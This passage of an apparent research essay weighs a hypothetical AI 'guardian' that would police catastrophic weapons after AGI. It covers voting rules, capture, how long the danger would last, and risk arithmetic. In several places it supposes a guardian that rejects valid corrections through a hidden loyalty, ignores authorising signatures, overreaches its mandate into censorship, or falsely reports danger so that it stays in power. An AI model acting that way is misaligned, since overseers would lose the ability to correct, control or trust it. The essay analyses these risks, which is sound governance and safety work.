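If the states can vote repeatedly, there is a stronger case for a fairly high threshold. With a threshold of seven states, and if the states reconsidered the question afresh each time, five rounds of voting would give about a 95% chance of correcting the mistake, while twenty attempts at capture would together have less than a 1% chance of success. The high threshold would delay most corrections without preventing them.

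A real government that benefits from a mistake will probably vote to keep it every time. In the United States, any 13 of the 50 states can block a constitutional amendment, and the 13 smallest have only about 4% of the population. The capture votes also wouldn't be independent if one political movement held power in several states.

Elections might not provide much protection either. MacAskill expects that, after AGI, most new beings will be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. A government could then win votes by creating digital citizens who sincerely support it. The founders would need to decide who counts as a voter, and the guardian would have to enforce that rule against governments that disagreed.

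Even a perfectly fair vote would only produce an instruction. The guardian would still have to accept the count and carry out the change.

### Conflicting orders and unlawful reprogramming

Giving several governments joint authority would stop any one of them from redirecting the guardian, but they might issue contradictory orders. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, technical methods can't fully resolve such conflicts, because someone must decide whose interests take precedence. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman recalls constitutional crises in Latin America in which the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court was sometimes divided, and the army ended up choosing the winner. A guardian could end up making the same kind of choice for the whole world.

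Whenever the guardian's overseers disagree, its founders could have it choose the action that is easiest to reverse. For example, it could seal a suspected weapons laboratory until a court ruled, instead of destroying it. In many cases this would limit the harm from a wrong decision. It wouldn't help if a pathogen was about to leave the building, or if patients were dying because the sealed laboratory made their medicine.

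Shulman also argues that military and police AIs must resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, because their refusal to overthrow a democracy would be useless if plotters could simply rewrite them. This argument is strong, and it applies equally to a guardian. But a guardian that resists unlawful changes must be able to tell which changes are lawful. An engineer who discovers a fatal flaw and tries to fix it without the required votes would look much like a plotter. A guardian with a hidden loyalty could also reject a valid correction by claiming that the vote was flawed.

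The founders could reduce the guardian's discretion by defining a lawful change as one that carries digital signatures from, say, judges in seven countries. The guardian would check the signatures without deciding whether the judges were right. People who wanted to capture the guardian would try to bribe, threaten or replace the judges, so the method would work only as long as enough of those courts stayed independent. A guardian that was no longer aligned could also ignore the signatures.

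### Narrow mandates and outside force

A narrower mandate gives the founders fewer chances to make a mistake and leaves more for later generations to decide. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, says that committing now to a particular vision of the future "would be a great mistake". He prefers to aim for what he calls viatopia, a condition in which existential risk is very low and society can work out where to go next. A guardian that only prevented a few catastrophic acts could support viatopia.

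But the mandate might not stay narrow in practice. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that wants to keep its power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology led people to want to replace the institution, it would have to give up one of these aims. A guardian might face the same choice if public opinion turned against it while dangerous weapons were still easy to build. It could justify censorship or a ban on harmless research as necessary for its one task. A court could rule that this exceeded the mandate, but the guardian would command the only force able to enforce the ruling.

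All these remedies rely on the guardian's cooperation unless someone outside it is strong enough to force it to comply. People could try to build a guardian stronger than any single state or small alliance but weaker than most of the world's states together. It could stop one government from making a weapon, but a large coalition could still correct or remove it without its consent. The argument that an institution could last for millions of years assumes uncontested dominance, so it wouldn't apply to this guardian, which would be less durable.

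This balance would be hard to maintain while technology was changing fast. A few software improvements might make the guardian much stronger, or one state might outgrow the rest. To keep up, the other states would need powerful armies and advanced AI, which a hostile government could also use to build the weapons the guardian is meant to prevent.

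## How long the years after AGI would stay dangerous

A guardian that most of the world's states could still overpower might last for decades, but nobody could count on it for centuries. Whether decades are enough depends on when the danger ends, and so does how much risk states should accept to install a guardian.

### The time of perils hypothesis

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that on many planets a species discovers science and soon gains the power to destroy itself. Some restrain themselves and "safely pass through the time of perils", and the rest perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that humanity is living through the "hinge of history", and that it will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely over the next few centuries.

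Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) dates the start of the period of high risk to the first atomic test in 1945. Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the hundred years after the book's publication, with misaligned AI as the largest source of risk. He doubts that the period can last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either bring the risk down or fall victim to it. That is a good reason to think that high risk can't last, but not to think that it will end well.

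According to the more optimistic time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

### Why constant risk makes the future short

In Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on that drop. He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

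v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, with later risks unchanged, gains f × v, where v is the value of one century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one more century. The gain does not depend on r, the risk per century, because two effects cancel exactly in this model. Riley Harris explains them in a summary of the paper: when risk is high, there is little future to save, and when risk is low, halving it changes the chance of survival very little.

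Thorstad then adds a time of perils. The risk stays at r for N centuries and afterwards falls to a lower level s for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f × v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which never exceeds f × v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. For a 10% cut in a risk of 20%, the formula gives these values, measured in centuries like the present one:

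| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(In one place Thorstad's text gives 160 where his table and formula give 16.) Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should do a lot to improve those odds. The second is almost certain to die and might as well enjoy the time left.

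The drop in risk has to come soon and be very large and lasting. At a constant yearly risk, the average time until catastrophe is one divided by that risk, so cutting the risk from 0.5% a year to 0.05% only extends the average from 200 years to 2,000.

Most of these results concern actions that reduce risk for a single century, but a guardian is supposed to reduce risk for as long as it exists. Thorstad calculates that cutting the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. If the risk is 20% per century, a 10% cut is worth about half a century, a 90% cut 45 centuries and a 99% cut 495. Thorstad notes that eliminating all risk forever would have infinite value, but says he knows of no proposal that could do it. Supporters of a permanent guardian are proposing something very close to this. His model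 doesn't count against them, but it shows that most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points of risk reduction.

### What could bring the risk down without AI

Sagan put his hope in wisdom, which he thought had fallen behind technology. Thorstad finds this too vague to justify expecting a huge fall in risk. He tests one version, in which humanity becomes more united and so cares about everyone's survival. A large country already contains a good part of humanity, so he calculates that unity would make safety at most twenty times as important to whoever decides. (For the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, the figure is nearer 24.)

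That calculation leaves out the main benefit of unity. A united world would have no race to superintelligence, so the risk would fall even if people cared no more about humanity than before.

Thorstad has more respect for a 2020 economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk may rise for several centuries but then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous too. For example, a machine built to deflect asteroids could also be used to send one towards the Earth.

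He also points out that the model assumes society divides its resources in the best possible way. In practice, countries tend to leave global safety to one another. A close coalition or a singleton might come closer to the best division, so Aschenbrenner's result is better evidence that a well-governed world could become safe than that the present one will.

Settling other planets would help mostly against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of the risk. Ord puts their share at one in ten thousand over the next century. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be very unlikely to spare a small Martian colony. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but they are millennia away.

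Thorstad mentions only in a footnote that AI might end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity that manages the risks, and he sets the possibility aside as too complicated for one paper. A reader of Harris's summary objected that AGI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another replied that the paper had still shown how much depends on that hypothesis, and that the idea of a godlike AI that fixes everything was "severely unproven". Both have a point, because the objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but Thorstad's doubts about the hypothesis don't yet address its most popular defence.

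### Whether aligned superintelligence would bring the fall

David Bernard examined that defence for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He divides it into 18 premises, five of which concern whether aligned AI would make the risk fall and keep it low:

1. Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
2. It also removes the danger from misaligned AI.
3. It stays aligned indefinitely.
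4. Nobody with bad aims ever controls an AI that simply does what its developers intend.
5. No unforeseen danger destroys humanity first.

Bernard doesn't assign a probability to each premise, but he thinks a low probability for the full set is reasonable, and mentions figures below 1%. A long list of premises can have a low joint probability even if each one is likely. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), the probability that all 18 are true would be 1.8%. But many of the 18 concern other matters, such as whether animals will have good lives in the far future. Under the same assumption, the probability that the five listed above are all true would be 33%. Even those five are stricter than necessary, because the dangerous period could end without the risk staying low forever.

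The first premise could come true in two ways. Technology might favour defence, or AI might stop people from using weapons that can't be defended against. Rethink Priorities considers the first impossible to predict from present evidence and warns that the second might require more surveillance than people would accept.

An AI that stops people everywhere from using such weapons is a guardian. So someone who expects aligned superintelligence to end the danger within a few years may be assuming that a guardian will exist. If so, their forecast isn't a reason to do without one. To decide whether a guardian is worth its risks, people need to know how long the danger would last without one.

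In that case the outcome depends mostly on defence, which has to work against every catastrophic weapon that many people could afford. Even if good air filters kept out mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise), they would do nothing against swarms of insect-sized drones. Still, each successful defence lets people safely share somewhat more powerful AI before anyone has to restrict it. If attackers have a large advantage only in biotechnology, as one participant in the discussion of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suspected, strict control of a few kinds of laboratory might be enough.

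According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, when power is divided, AIs that follow their controllers' intentions might be able to stop hostile ones, but only in ways their controllers want. For example, a company's AI might detect a rogue system in another country and be able to shut it down, but the company's lawyers might forbid it to try.

Some dangers may be impossible for any AI to prevent. Bernard names supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, but by Ord's estimate such events are too rare to keep the world in a dangerous period. War between great powers is a more serious concern, because AI might speed up arms races as well as help settle disputes.

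### A century in a decade

The dangerous period may be better measured by technological progress than by years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that this pace would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of that decade. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

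MacAskill and Moorhouse's model accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. With both included, the conservative scenario yields more than 300 years of progress. The estimate leaves out delays from experiments that need equipment or time, such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these delays will slow some fields severely, but that the average will still reach at least a century of progress in a decade because mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance much faster.

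But an average can hide a dangerous imbalance. AI might soon design pathogens a century more advanced than today's, while builders still install air filters at roughly today's speed.

To illustrate this pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and three months later the first bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People and their institutions don't speed up. It is as if the century had unfolded at its normal pace but everyone had been awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

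Some risks grow with the number of new inventions and others with the number of years. Suppose that each year of progress at the pre-AGI pace carries a 0.5% risk because of the weapons it brings, and that the dangerous period would last a century at that pace. The total risk is 39%. If AI compresses that century of progress into a decade, the yearly risk rises to 4.9% and the total is still 39%. Two forecasters who predict ten and a hundred dangerous years might therefore agree about the total risk.

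The risk of an accidental nuclear launch depends more on how many years pass than on how much technology advances. At 0.1% a year, it would add up to about 10% over a century but only 1% over a decade, so fitting a century of progress into a decade would reduce the risk if that progress led to safety. Faster progress would increase the danger where defences take a fixed number of years to put in place. If installing air filters in most buildings takes ten years, the world must get through ten years' worth of new pathogens at the old pace of progress, but a hundred years' worth if progress is ten times faster.

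### Estimates of how long

The shortest estimates concern the peak of the danger. *AI Safety Tax Dynamics*, an essay by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, places that peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. This is plausible, because weaker systems can do less damage, and anyone building much stronger ones should already have trustworthy AI to help. The world might pass through that range in months in a fast intelligence explosion, or over many years in a slow one. But this reasoning mainly concerns misaligned AI, and cheap weapons could still be spreading after the peak.

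A LessWrong comment on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024), an essay about how AI could entrench those who already hold power, gives another estimate. The commenter expected the next ten years to be fragile, with attack much easier than defence, and thought some cohesive authority would have to prevent self-replicating harms such as bioweapons and rogue AI during that time. This authority could be a world government or a coalition of AIs and humans, and needn't be a single AI. The commenter thought defensive technology might have made divided power safe again more than about fifty years ahead.

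This suggests that the world might need a single authority for several decades and then be able to do without it. The comment includes no calculation and describes defence catching up only as a possibility. Still, it is one of the few estimates that specify what would have to change before the authority could step down.

Shulman, whom Bernard quotes, thinks it quite likely that the yearly risk will approach zero "within a few centuries if civilization survives", partly because aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources. He gives civilisation a better than even chance of reaching such a robust state. Goertzel would limit his AI Nanny to 200 years.

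These numbers are hard to compare because they may assume different speeds of progress. At ten times the old pace, 200 years of technological progress would take 20 years, and the fifty years in the LessWrong comment would contain 500 years of progress. Goertzel's nanny was also meant to delay the Singularity. Slowing dangerous research would lengthen the period, so a guardian that does this would have to last longer.

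The danger might also never end by itself, as Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis implies if attack stays easier than defence. Bernard adds that AI might bring humanity safely through one time of perils only for another to follow. On this view, a guardian with a fifty-year term would only postpone the catastrophe, unless people used the time to build a permanent replacement. Humanity would then have to choose between a permanent authority of some kind, giving up the technology, and accepting a short future.

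Of these estimates, several decades seems the most reasonable guess for a world without a guardian. Building physical defences and changing institutions takes years even with excellent advice. The danger would last for centuries only if progress were slow or attackers had a lasting advantage. But nobody has good evidence against such an advantage, so we should assign a substantial probability to the danger lasting much longer than several decades.

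### When a guardian would be worth the risk

All the figures in these calculations are illustrative. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% over 10 years, 61% over 50 and 13% over 200.

Suppose that a guardian causes an existential catastrophe at its launch with probability p, and otherwise removes all existential risk. Without it, the world faces a hazard rate h for T years and is safe afterwards. The chance of a good outcome is 1 − p with the guardian and (1 − h)^T without it. The guardian is therefore worth installing only if

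p < 1 − (1 − h)^T.

The table gives the highest acceptable value of p:

| Yearly risk without a guardian | Danger lasts 10 years | 50 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |

Someone who is unsure how long the danger would last should average over the possibilities. If the risk is 0.5% a year, a 40% chance of ten dangerous years, a 40% chance of fifty and a 20% chance of two hundred give a limit of about 23%. More than half of that comes from the 200-year case, although it is the least likely. The argument for a guardian may therefore depend largely on a scenario its supporters don't expect. They could instead wait to see whether the danger persists, provided that installing a guardian later would still be possible.

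The formula also doesn't account for when the risk occurs. A yearly risk of 4% for five years followed by 0.1% for 45 years gives a total risk of 22%, the same as a steady 0.5% for fifty years. Suppose it takes five years to build the enforcement machines and finish negotiations. A guardian installed then could remove the remaining risk, which is 20% in the steady case but only 4% when the risk is concentrated in the first five years. If the danger peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence, a guardian may arrive too late for most of it, and what states do in those first years matters more.

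Some risk would remain under the guardian, because its goals might drift or somebody might capture it. In the case with a limit of 22%, the danger would have lasted fifty years. If the guardian stays for 200 years and adds a risk of 0.1% a year, the limit falls to about 5%. A guardian that outlasts the danger can therefore add nearly as much risk as it removed. The drop is so large partly because the calculation treats a world without a guardian as safe after fifty years. If that world also had a risk of 0.1% a year from then on, the limit would be about 18%.

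Lock-in also lowers the limit. If a guardian that worked as intended still had a 10% chance of locking in an error that ruined most of humanity's future, the limit in the original fifty-year case would fall from 22% to 13.5%. If the world with a guardian also faced the 200 years of residual risk, while the world without one became perfectly safe by itself, no value of p would be low enough to justify the guardian. Even if its launch were certain to succeed, the chance of a good outcome would be 74% with it and 78% without it. An enforceable expiry date would therefore be very valuable.

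The alternatives to a guardian include treaties as well as doing nothing. If a treaty cut the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.2% for fifty years without adding dangers of its own, a guardian would need a less than 10% chance of failure to be the better choice.

A guardian that passes the test today might still be better next year. Suppose it has a 20% chance of failure, research cuts the remaining chance by a tenth each year, and the yearly risk while waiting is 0.5%. Installing it at once gives an 80% chance of success, slightly better than the 78% without it. Waiting 14 years gives 89%. As in Bostrom's timing model for superintelligence, waiting eventually stops helping. In this example, that happens when the chance of failure falls to about 5%.

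All these calculations treat every catastrophe as final, so they leave out setbacks that survivors could recover from. They also count only the chance of a good outcome for humanity, not the independence states would lose.

### Signs that the danger was over

A long calm would be poor evidence of safety. A yearly risk of 5% would still leave an 8% chance of fifty years without catastrophe. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% a year by waiting would take about 3,000 years. Survivors would also see no extinction in their past, however high the risk had been.

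Better evidence would come from tests and near misses. Bernard's conditions for a lasting fall in risk suggest what to look for:

- Independent teams with the newest AI try for years to design attacks that would get past the defences actually in use, and they keep failing.
- Somebody releases a misaligned AI, by accident or on purpose, and ordinary defences contain it without emergency measures.
- Auditors reliably find the hidden loyalties that rival states plant as tests, through several generations of AI.
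- Leaders who control powerful AI lose office and hand it over peacefully.
- No state could gain a decisive strategic advantage by striking first or by getting a few months ahead.
- Forecasters foresee most dangerous inventions, and defences are ready before the weapons spread.

The last of these matters most for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. If major inventions kept surprising the experts, success against known weapons would be little evidence that we could defend against the next one.

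A guardian would make it harder to tell how dangerous the world still was, because its protection would hide what might happen without it. People could find out by having it stand down in stages. It might first stop policing a weapon that defences had handled well in tests, while keeping the ability to resume. States would have to start with threats that spread slowly enough to contain, since they might not recover from a single mistake with a fast-spreading pathogen. They would also need to judge the results with their own experts and AI systems, because a guardian trying to stay in power could always report that the world was not yet safe.

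## Which large mistakes of the first decades could not be undone

If a guardian stopped policing one kind of weapon and the test went badly, it could start again. Other mistakes in the first decades after AGI would allow no second attempt, or would allow one only after billions of people had died. They differ in who, if anybody, could put them right:

| Mistake | Example | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
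| Extinction | A misaligned AI kills everyone | Nobody |
| Permanent bad order | A ruler's loyal AIs enforce his wishes indefinitely | Nobody with the power to do so |
| Setback | An engineered pandemic kills 95% of people | The survivors' descendants, perhaps centuries later |
| Ordinary error | A treaty bans a virus that doctors need | Later governments, if the rules let them |

An ordinary error becomes permanent if nobody keeps the power to correct it.

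### A second run through the danger

Setbacks, which MacAskill defines as catastrophes that return civilisation to the technology of at least a century earlier, used to look much less important for the long run than extinction. He had argued that even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, the 8 million survivors would have a well over 95% chance of eventually regaining today's technology. In December 2025 he pointed out that if the collapse came after humanity had safely built superintelligence, the survivors' descendants would have to build and align advanced AI again. He calls this added danger Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder uphill.

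Let p be the chance of existential catastrophe in the first run, and q the chance of a setback if humanity survives that run. If the second run is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

p + (1 − p) × q × p.

MacAskill takes p from Ord's estimate of about 17% for this century and supposes q is 10%. The second run then adds 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4%, which raises the total from about 17% to 18.4%. Ord's estimate matches p only roughly, because it covers everything that might go wrong in a century, including some things that might go wrong after AGI.

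The effect is proportionally much larger for nuclear war, which could destroy civilisation but would probably leave survivors. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war after AGI causes a setback, and a 10% risk of existential catastrophe in the second run. Together these add 0.5 percentage points, so the total is about 0.6%, six times the direct risk. The 5% is only an illustration, and at 1% the total would be 0.2%.

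Civilisation could also collapse and recover more than once. Suppose every run carries the same risks, where p is the chance of existential catastrophe and q is the chance that a run without one ends in a collapse from which civilisation recovers. The eventual chance of existential catastrophe is then p / (1 − (1 − p)q). With Ord's 17% for p, this gives 18.5% when q is 10%, which is barely more than with a single rerun, and 29% when q is 50%.

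MacAskill suspects that the second run would be more dangerous than the first, because he thinks society is currently on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If the first run carried a 5% risk and the second 20%, a 10% chance of a setback that led to a second run would add about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the original risk.

One commenter gave a good reason to expect the opposite. A 10% risk that alignment fails could mean that each attempt has a separate 10% chance of failing. It could also mean that alignment is either easy or impossible, and people are 90% sure it is easy. In that case, one success proves that it is easy, and the second run carries no such risk. MacAskill accepted that this lowers the risk from misaligned AI in a second run, but added that engineered pandemics look more like a separate risk each time.

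The truth about alignment probably lies between these two. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment always works and a 20% chance that it fails half the time. The risk in the first run is again 10%, but it falls only to 5.6% after one success.

### What survivors would remember

A second run would be much safer if survivors kept the knowledge of how to align AI. MacAskill thinks they would lose most of it. Most of the written work is stored digitally, and digital storage doesn't last long without maintenance. Solid-state drives can start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep it for longer, but their moving parts fail. GitHub, which hosts software, has stored code in the Arctic on film meant to last 500 to 1,000 years, but a collapsed society would struggle to find working computers to run it on.

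Much of the knowledge about alignment isn't written down. A few researchers know which training methods worked and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. Farming skills would survive a collapse because so many people have them, but a disaster that killed 90–99% of humanity would probably kill most alignment researchers and leave the survivors busy finding food. MacAskill therefore wants people to put the main findings on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal and store copies in several places.

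Several commenters were more hopeful, because copying files to new devices is cheap and the most important ideas might fit into a small book. Later generations would also have a strong economic reason to recover old research, and knowing that an earlier civilisation had built something like AGI might make them more careful.

Another commenter pointed out that robots don't catch diseases or need crops. Once robots ran the mines, factories and power stations, a pandemic could kill most people without destroying technology or expert knowledge. This objection is strong for pandemics, but only after industry has built the robots, and it is much weaker for a nuclear war that also destroyed the power stations.

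In his EA Forum comments (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that survivors might be worse off if they remembered how to build powerful AI but not how to align it than if they forgot both. But he also wonders whether remembering how to build it might help, because researchers need capable systems to study. He thinks losing even ten years of progress could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period, and that a loss of that size is more likely than losing a century.

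A commenter called OscarD replied that, in a simple model, what matters is whether the catastrophe destroys every aligned superintelligence, not the number of years. On this view, a guardian with copies in several well-protected places could spare survivors from going through the dangerous period again, even if it had failed to prevent the war.

### Whether alignment or global governance comes first

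MacAskill's draft said that the first run ends when the world has both aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. Cotton-Barratt objected that such a world would be much less exposed to later catastrophes, and asked whether MacAskill had meant AGI. MacAskill conceded the point and said that the first run should end once people have solved alignment, even for superintelligence, and that this happens before good global governance.

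Cotton-Barratt thought it "pretty up in the air" whether people should aim first for alignment or for good governance, since reaching either would help with the other. He expected them to get important work out of AI before they had good governance. But good governance might then give them time to solve the harder parts of alignment slowly.

MacAskill's argument depends on people solving alignment before they establish good governance. Sisyphus risk is largest in that case, because rival states could still start a catastrophic war that destroys the solution. This is close to the world that Herd fears, in which many people control obedient AGIs and no authority restrains them. If good governance came first, a catastrophic war would be less likely, and there would be less alignment knowledge to lose.

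Cotton-Barratt seems right that either alignment or governance could come first, partly because governments can influence the order. A verified halt would put governance first, whereas a race leaves no time for it. If alignment comes first, a guardian might seem the quickest way to prevent a war among the owners of aligned AIs. If governance comes first, states already have a shared authority and can take their time deciding whether an AI should take over any of its work.

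### A modest argument for concentrated power

MacAskill calls the possibility of a second run a modest argument for a more unipolar world, in which one broadly trusted coalition controls the leading AI and much of the world's military power. Fewer governments could then start a global war, and it would be easier to coordinate defences against pandemics and retire dangerous technologies. He doesn't claim this settles the matter, and he calls a malevolent or incompetent sole power terrifying.

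He also doubts that a stable, aligned AGI that everyone trusts to override national sovereignty would arrive in time to make setbacks irrelevant. He sees it as only one possible endpoint. Before then, several rival groups might control superintelligence while AI made biological weapons cheaper and wars faster. Very large mistakes could therefore still happen in the first few decades after AGI.

By his own figures, the argument is modest. If concentrated power cut the chance of a setback from 10% to 2%, total existential risk would fall by 0.83 × 0.08 × 0.17, or about 1.1 percentage points. If concentrating power added more than 1.1 points of risk through tyranny or misalignment, avoiding a second run would not by itself justify it. A guardian might also prevent direct extinction, which is a separate and larger benefit.

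Trying to concentrate power could cause a setback. As one commenter argued, leaders of nuclear states might launch a first strike rather than accept even benevolent foreign rule. If the attempt had an 8% chance of starting a war that destroyed civilisation, that would cancel the whole benefit. The risk is much smaller for a coalition that the major powers have joined willingly.

### What can wait for AI advice

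People may not need to settle hard questions now, because an aligned superintelligence could answer them better later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument for some problems. For example, if AI will soon be much better at discovering drugs, there is little point in spending more today on searching for them without it.

Waiting for a superintelligence's advice fails when the problem arrives before the advice, or when the chance to solve it disappears first. If a small group used fairly capable AI to seize a country, the superintelligence that came later would belong to that group, so nobody else could ask it to restore democracy. Some preparations, such as negotiating treaties and training officials, also take years however good the advice is.

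A commenter on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that the paper assumes somebody can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. If it is impossible, waiting for a superintelligence's advice on any problem is a mistake, and the case for a halt becomes much stronger.

Good advice helps only if leaders follow it. Shulman told 80,000 Hours how trustworthy AI might have reduced the damage from COVID-19. Officials in Wuhan may have feared that causing a panic would hurt their careers. An AI that national leaders trusted could have warned those leaders how much harm the outbreak was likely to do, and an official who followed its advice would have had an excuse. In the United States, the public health agency blocked other tests while it developed its own, which was faulty. An AI could have told the president how the delay threatened his re-election.

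Shulman's argument therefore requires leaders to care about results and trust their AI advisers, but not to be unselfish. Their own allies could build or audit these advisers. Voters could add pressure if a trusted public AI gave the same advice, because a politician who had ignored it would look worse when things went wrong. Shulman thinks that even 5% of voters changing sides for this reason would have an enormous effect.

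The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some social questions may be impossible to answer without experiments, that people often distrust reliable sources, and that politics is about power as well as truth. Shulman answered that some people already forecast such things better than others, so progress is possible. This is a convincing argument that good advice can exist, but a much weaker one that anybody would listen to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty, ideology or personal acquaintance.

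AI might make leaders harder to persuade. Shulman imagines Iran's ruling clerics discovering that some AIs weaken people's faith and others strengthen it, then choosing the faith-strengthening ones for the country and for themselves. A party that promoted whoever scored highest on an AI-generated loyalty index could end up with leaders who sincerely believed its propaganda. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

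An AI's reliability would be hardest to prove on decisions that can't be undone. Researchers can train a model on data up to a certain year and test its predictions of what happened next. This gives a lot of evidence about how well it predicts things like careers, because there are millions of separate careers to check. But the world has only one history of wars and recessions, so an AI's record on those would be short, and nobody could have a record on how best to divide the galaxy.

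A guardian could act even if leaders didn't listen, which would be an advantage when it was right. But when it was wrong, leaders couldn't ignore it, as a sensible leader can ignore a mistaken adviser.

### Who may claim resources in space

The last major space agreement, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, bars states from claiming territory in space but leaves many questions about mining unsettled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects governments to make major new agreements by around 2027. The paper compares space to the land Russia took between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. Russia's territory grew about fifty-fold, and the country still draws much of its power from that land.

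Claims on other stars could be even more lasting. Less than a minute of the Sun's output would be enough to launch a one-kilogram probe at 99% of the speed of light towards each of the 10 billion galaxies within reach. A probe could carry the information and machinery to start a new civilisation. A pursuer that left a year later would need about a century to catch it, even at almost the speed of light. Settlers might be able to defend a star system easily, for example by surrounding it with dust that would destroy fast-moving attackers.

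The decision about how to share the stars can wait for AI advice, but a rule is needed before then to stop anyone from taking them. The paper suggests an agreement that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the solar system for the time being, or without widespread approval. Governments should find this easier to accept before they know which of them will have the most powerful AI. Waiting would lose very little, since most of the reachable galaxies are up to 30 billion years' travel away.

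A guardian would probably lower the risk of error here. It could stop an early launch, and a launch stopped by mistake could go ahead later. This holds only while the ban on launches is temporary. A guardian that enforced one coalition's permanent division of space would do the same kind of harm as a successful land grab.

### What standing digital minds have

Nobody knows which AIs, if any, can feel, and companies have commercial reasons to obscure the answer. People want companions that seem to have feelings, so companies will probably build AIs that act as if they have them. But an AI that claimed rights would be inconvenient to own, so companies may also train AIs to deny being conscious or to say that they enjoy serving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which people have bred for rapid growth and keep in enormous numbers.

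The law might have to protect AIs' welfare, for instance by forbidding torture, and grant them rights such as wages, property or a vote. If every copy of an AI had one vote, the AIs that copied themselves fastest would hold most political power. Rights could also make it easier for AIs to take control, though AIs that could pursue their aims openly would have less reason to deceive people.

Votes for AIs would be the hardest of these to take back, because the AIs could use them to block any attempt. Governments could deny AIs the vote for now and decide later, with better advice. Protection against suffering can't wait in the same way, because a government that recognised its mistake after twenty years could free the AIs it still had but couldn't undo what they had already suffered. Precautions that sacrifice little, such as limits on creating AIs that might be conscious, therefore make sense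 before anybody knows whether AIs can suffer.

AI advice about digital minds is also less trustworthy than AI advice on most subjects, because an AI's opinion of them may reflect how its makers trained it. This also applies to a guardian, which might be a digital mind itself. Giving it authority over the question would raise the risk of error by making one system's trained opinion binding everywhere. It might still be useful for enforcing a minimum standard that states had agreed on, such as a ban on torture.

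### Who writes the rules for superintelligent systems

Developers already write documents that specify how their AIs should behave. A document for a superintelligence would have to settle conflicts that constitutions often leave to courts. How sure must the AI be that a president's order is unconstitutional before it refuses? Should it help a politician gain power by legal means that would weaken democracy?

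The rules also shape the AI's advice. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a superintelligent adviser might flatter its users or encourage them to question their views, and it might serve a leader's private interests or refuse to. So people can't leave the first version of the rules to a later AI, because its recommendations would depend on rules somebody had already written. They can leave many of the details to it, provided the first version lets people change the rules.

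A guardian would raise the risk more here than in the other two cases, because its rules would apply everywhere at once. When several developers write different rules, people can compare the results, and a mistake in one document needn't affect every system. Publishing the guardian's rules could still make a treaty easier if governments could verify that it followed them, because they would know how it was supposed to behave. An interim charter would give later governments a chance to revise the rules.

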